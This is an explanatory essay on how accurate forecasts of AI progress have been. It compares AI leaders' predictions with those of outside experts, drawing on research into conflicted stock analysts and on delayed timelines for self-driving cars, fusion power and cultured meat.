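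The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a larger mistake over a shorter period. In late 2025 the institute asked what share of the hardest problems in a programming contest AI would solve. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

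The test had only 15 problems, however, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%). A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more of 15 about one time in 20. One reader of the institute's report pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems, each solving only one, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the total. The experts were too pessimistic, but probably by less than this result alone suggests.

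A larger record points the same way. In 2022 the institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament, and 38 of its questions have now resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
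| Score reached on a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median expert had expected 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

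Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. A group can therefore be optimistic for the same reasons in every field, while the accuracy of its forecasts varies with the technology.

#### Forecasts for 2025

Not everyone underestimated AI. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them with a strong interest in AI, predicted that year's progress in a survey that Epoch AI later scored. Half of them expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

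| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were close on two of the tests, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were among the most enthusiastic about AI. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some, but not most, of that error.

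Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group's slight lead could be due to chance. A good record on milestones is limited evidence that someone's AGI date is right, because two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about AGI if they interpret those scores differently.

### Did the leaders err more?

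The simplest common scale is how long the forecaster expected to wait and how long the wait really was:

| Forecaster | Claim | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code, counting only Anthropic's | June to September 2025 | May to September 2026 | About a year too early |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | 2025 | Not by late 2026 | At least a year too early |
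| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Not by late 2026, on his own account | At least a year too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Measurable progress during 2025 | The scenario's pace | About 65% of that pace | Too early |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Simple Python programs | About 2027 | 2023 or 2024 | Three to four years too late |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, late 2025 | 33% on hard programming problems | End of 2030 | Soon after the survey | About five years too late |

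The leaders' predictions were too early and most of the disinterested experts' were too late, which is what we would expect if incentives distorted the leaders' predictions. But the leaders' predictions weren't further off than the experts'. Anthropic took about three times as long to reach 90% as Amodei had said it would, and the wait for AI that could write simple Python programs was a fifth to two-fifths as long as the researchers had expected.

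The two groups also predicted different things. The researchers and the institute's panel forecast how well AI would do on tests, while Amodei forecast how much a company's engineers would use it, which depends on habits, security checks and management as well as on what the AI can do. If AI's abilities tend to arrive sooner than people expect and its adoption later, both groups could have been unbiased and still missed in opposite directions. The revenue figures count against this explanation, because sales, one measure of adoption, also beat the forecasts.

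AI leaders are also predicting when their own projects will finish, and people underestimate how long such projects will take even when no money is involved. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. They worked at about 61% of the pace they had predicted, which is close to the AI Futures Project's score for 2025. An executive who asks his engineers when a system will be ready may adopt their optimism, whether or not he has a financial stake.

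Six rows are too few to separate these causes, and people remember leaders' claims partly because they were bold. A fair comparison would require asking executives and outsiders the same question on the same day. Nobody has published one for AI, but economists have made a similar comparison for stock analysts.

### Analysts whose employers have a stake

Brokerage firms employ analysts who publish forecasts and tell investors which shares to buy. Some of these firms also earn large fees as underwriters, organising a company's first sale of shares, which gives their analysts a reason to praise the client. Analysts at other firms cover the same companies without that incentive.

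A classic 1999 study by the economists Roni Michaely and Kent Womack compared recommendations from underwriters' analysts with those from analysts at other firms, using American companies that had gone public in 1990 and 1991. In the month after underwriters could first publish research on a new company, their analysts issued 50% more buy recommendations on it than analysts at other firms did. Over the two years after listing, the shares that analysts at other firms recommended outperformed those that underwriters' analysts recommended by more than 50 percentage points.

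That gap overstates what investors lost by following underwriters' recommendations, because it includes price changes before the recommendation. Underwriters tended to recommend clients whose shares had been falling, as if to support the price, while other analysts tended to recommend shares that had been rising. Michaely and Womack also found that a bank's advice about its own clients was usually worse than its advice about other banks' clients, so differences in skill between banks can't explain the result.

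A company might choose a bank because the bank's analyst already likes the company. Michaely and Womack thought a conflict of interest was a more likely explanation, partly because investment professionals they surveyed thought so too. Neither the survey nor the share prices can completely rule out the first explanation.

In later research, the bias depended on what the analyst was forecasting. Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols reported in 1998 that underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth than other analysts, but their forecasts of the next years' earnings were not generally higher. Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen found a similar pattern in a 2012 paper, using data on how much brokerage firms earned from each line of business. Errors in quarterly earnings forecasts were unrelated to the size of the conflict, but analysts at firms that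 depended more on trading commissions were more optimistic about long-term growth.

Companies publish their earnings every three months, so an analyst who exaggerates the next quarter's earnings soon looks foolish. Few people go back to check an analyst's five-year growth forecasts.

Research on stock analysts also offers a way to tell strategic statements from motivated belief. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar reasoned in 2014 that a sincerely optimistic analyst should be optimistic in everything he publishes. One who is only trying to attract small investors should exaggerate in his recommendations, which they read, but not in his earnings forecasts, which professionals use. They found many analysts who exaggerated only in their recommendations, and more of them where the conflict of interest was greater. Emails that New York's attorney general published in 2002 fit this finding,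 because they showed Merrill Lynch analysts privately mocking shares they were recommending to the public. No comparable private messages from AI leaders about AGI dates have emerged.

Whether such a bias does harm depends on the audience. In earlier work, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large investors discounted advice from analysts with conflicts of interest, while small investors tended to take it literally.

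### Self-driving cars

Musk has promised self-driving Teslas almost every year since 2015:

| When he spoke | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About two years |
| October 2016 | A Tesla that drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robot taxis | 2020 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of a car that can drive itself anywhere | End of 2020 |
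| January 2022 | Self-driving that is safer than a human driver | End of 2022 |
| October 2024 | Teslas driving without supervision in Texas and California | 2025 |

In June 2025 Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car to supervise. None of the six promises came true on time. Over nine years, the promised date was never more than about two years away, which is what a bias towards early dates should produce.

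Musk had a direct reason to name early dates. Tesla has sold "Full Self-Driving" as an option since October 2016, charging thousands of dollars in advance, and buyers would have had little reason to pay if they thought the feature was ten years away.

People who weren't selling self-driving cars made the same mistake, though less often. In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted that from 2020 its readers would ride in cars only as passengers. Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on automated driving for decades, made the most useful independent forecast. He wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves in every situation would not arrive until about 2075.

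The gap between Musk and Shladover was therefore more than 50 years, but part of it comes from how success is defined. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. If that service counts, Musk was only a few years early about the technology, though wrong about whose cars would use it. Nobody has yet met Shladover's standard, and his own date could still prove far too late.

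### Fusion power

Fusion companies, like OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years, need investors because they have nothing to sell yet, and they stay in that position for many years. Several have missed their predicted dates. In 2021 Helion, in which Altman has invested, expected that in 2024 its next machine would produce more electricity than it used. Helion finished the machine only around the end of 2024, and had not announced that result by the end of 2025.

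Financial need doesn't explain every overoptimistic prediction in the fusion industry. In 2014 the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype of a small fusion reactor in five years, but it never produced one. Lockheed earns its money from aircraft and missiles, so its share price hardly depended on fusion. The engineers running the project had more to gain, since they needed the company to keep paying for it.

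Comparisons with outside experts suggest a smaller gap than these failures do. In a 2023 survey by the industry's trade association, 25 of roughly 40 fusion companies expected the first plant to supply electricity to a grid before 2035. Two years earlier, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had recommended aiming for a pilot plant between 2035 and 2040. The companies' dates were perhaps five years earlier than the committee's.

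Neither date has arrived, and the committee was setting a target rather than making a forecast. Europe's public fusion programme has planned for a demonstration plant around the middle of the century, but governments can spend slowly, and private investors usually won't wait that long. Private projects may therefore have earlier dates partly because they really do move faster.

### Cultured meat

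The largest collection of dated predictions in any of these industries is about cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells instead of taking from slaughtered animals. In 2021 the magazine *Mother Jones* published 186 of these predictions, mostly by cultured meat companies. Of these and 87 others that researchers had gathered by then, 84 had come due. Nine were correct and 75 were wrong.

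If the dates had been honest median estimates, the companies should have met about half of them. One of the companies, now called Eat Just, said in 2017 that it would be selling cultured meat in 2018. It made its first sale in Singapore in December 2020, so it took about three times as long as predicted.

The 89% failure rate still exaggerates the bias, for the same reason that a list of expired AGI dates does. The other 189 predictions named later years, so nobody could score them yet. People who think cultured meat will never be affordable also rarely publish a date, so they don't appear in the collection.

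People with different interests have estimated the cost of making cultured meat, which allows a comparison. In 2021 the consultancy CE Delft used figures from companies in the industry to estimate that it could cost about $6 a kilogram by 2030. CE Delft did the work for the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat. The chemical engineer David Humbird, whom Open Philanthropy paid for an independent analysis, estimated about $37 a kilogram for the cheaper of two factory designs. The sixfold difference comes mostly from technical assumptions, such as the price of the nutrients that feed the cells. CE Delft assumed that the industry would solve problems that Humbird expected to remain.

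### What carries over to AGI

The research on analysts is the best evidence that a financial stake can bias forecasts outside a laboratory, because it compares people judging the same companies. If conflicted analysts are careful about next quarter's earnings but optimistic about growth in five years, that suggests AI leaders are more likely to be biased about AGI than about their next model's test scores.

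The size of the analysts' bias doesn't show how biased AI leaders' forecasts are. No formula converts 50% more recommendations into a number of years. An analyst also can't make a company's earnings grow by forecasting them, whereas an AI leader who persuades investors that AGI is close may raise enough money to bring it closer. A forecast that was biased when it was made could therefore turn out to be accurate.

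Self-driving cars, fusion reactors and cultivated meat are also poor guides because critics choose them for being late. Solar power suggests the opposite lesson, since the International Energy Agency underestimated its growth for years, and AI has already beaten many experts' forecasts. The developers of the late technologies also had to make cars work in traffic, run reactors at the temperature of a star or grow meat from living cells in tanks, whereas companies can release a new AI model to millions of users in a day.

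The records can still indicate how large a reasonable discount would be.

Example:

In January 2026 Amodei said that AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner might be one to two years away.

If progress is 65% as fast as he expects, the wait becomes about 18 to 37 months, ending between mid-2027 and early 2029. If it takes three times as long as he said, as reaching his figure for code did at Anthropic, it ends between early 2029 and early 2032.

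Even the larger correction leaves him about 15 years ahead of the 2047 date in the researchers' survey. The researchers' date should also be corrected, but toward an earlier one, because they expected AI to master Python later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 experts on the institute's panel expected AI to have a larger effect than they had nine months earlier. Adjusting a new forecast by a single past error is crude, however, and Musk's record on cars would justify a far larger discount than Amodei's on code.

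An analyst who forecasts earnings of $2 a share learns within months whether he was right, and so do his readers. There is no agreed test for AGI, so Altman and Hassabis could disagree about whether it had arrived without either having to admit a mistake.
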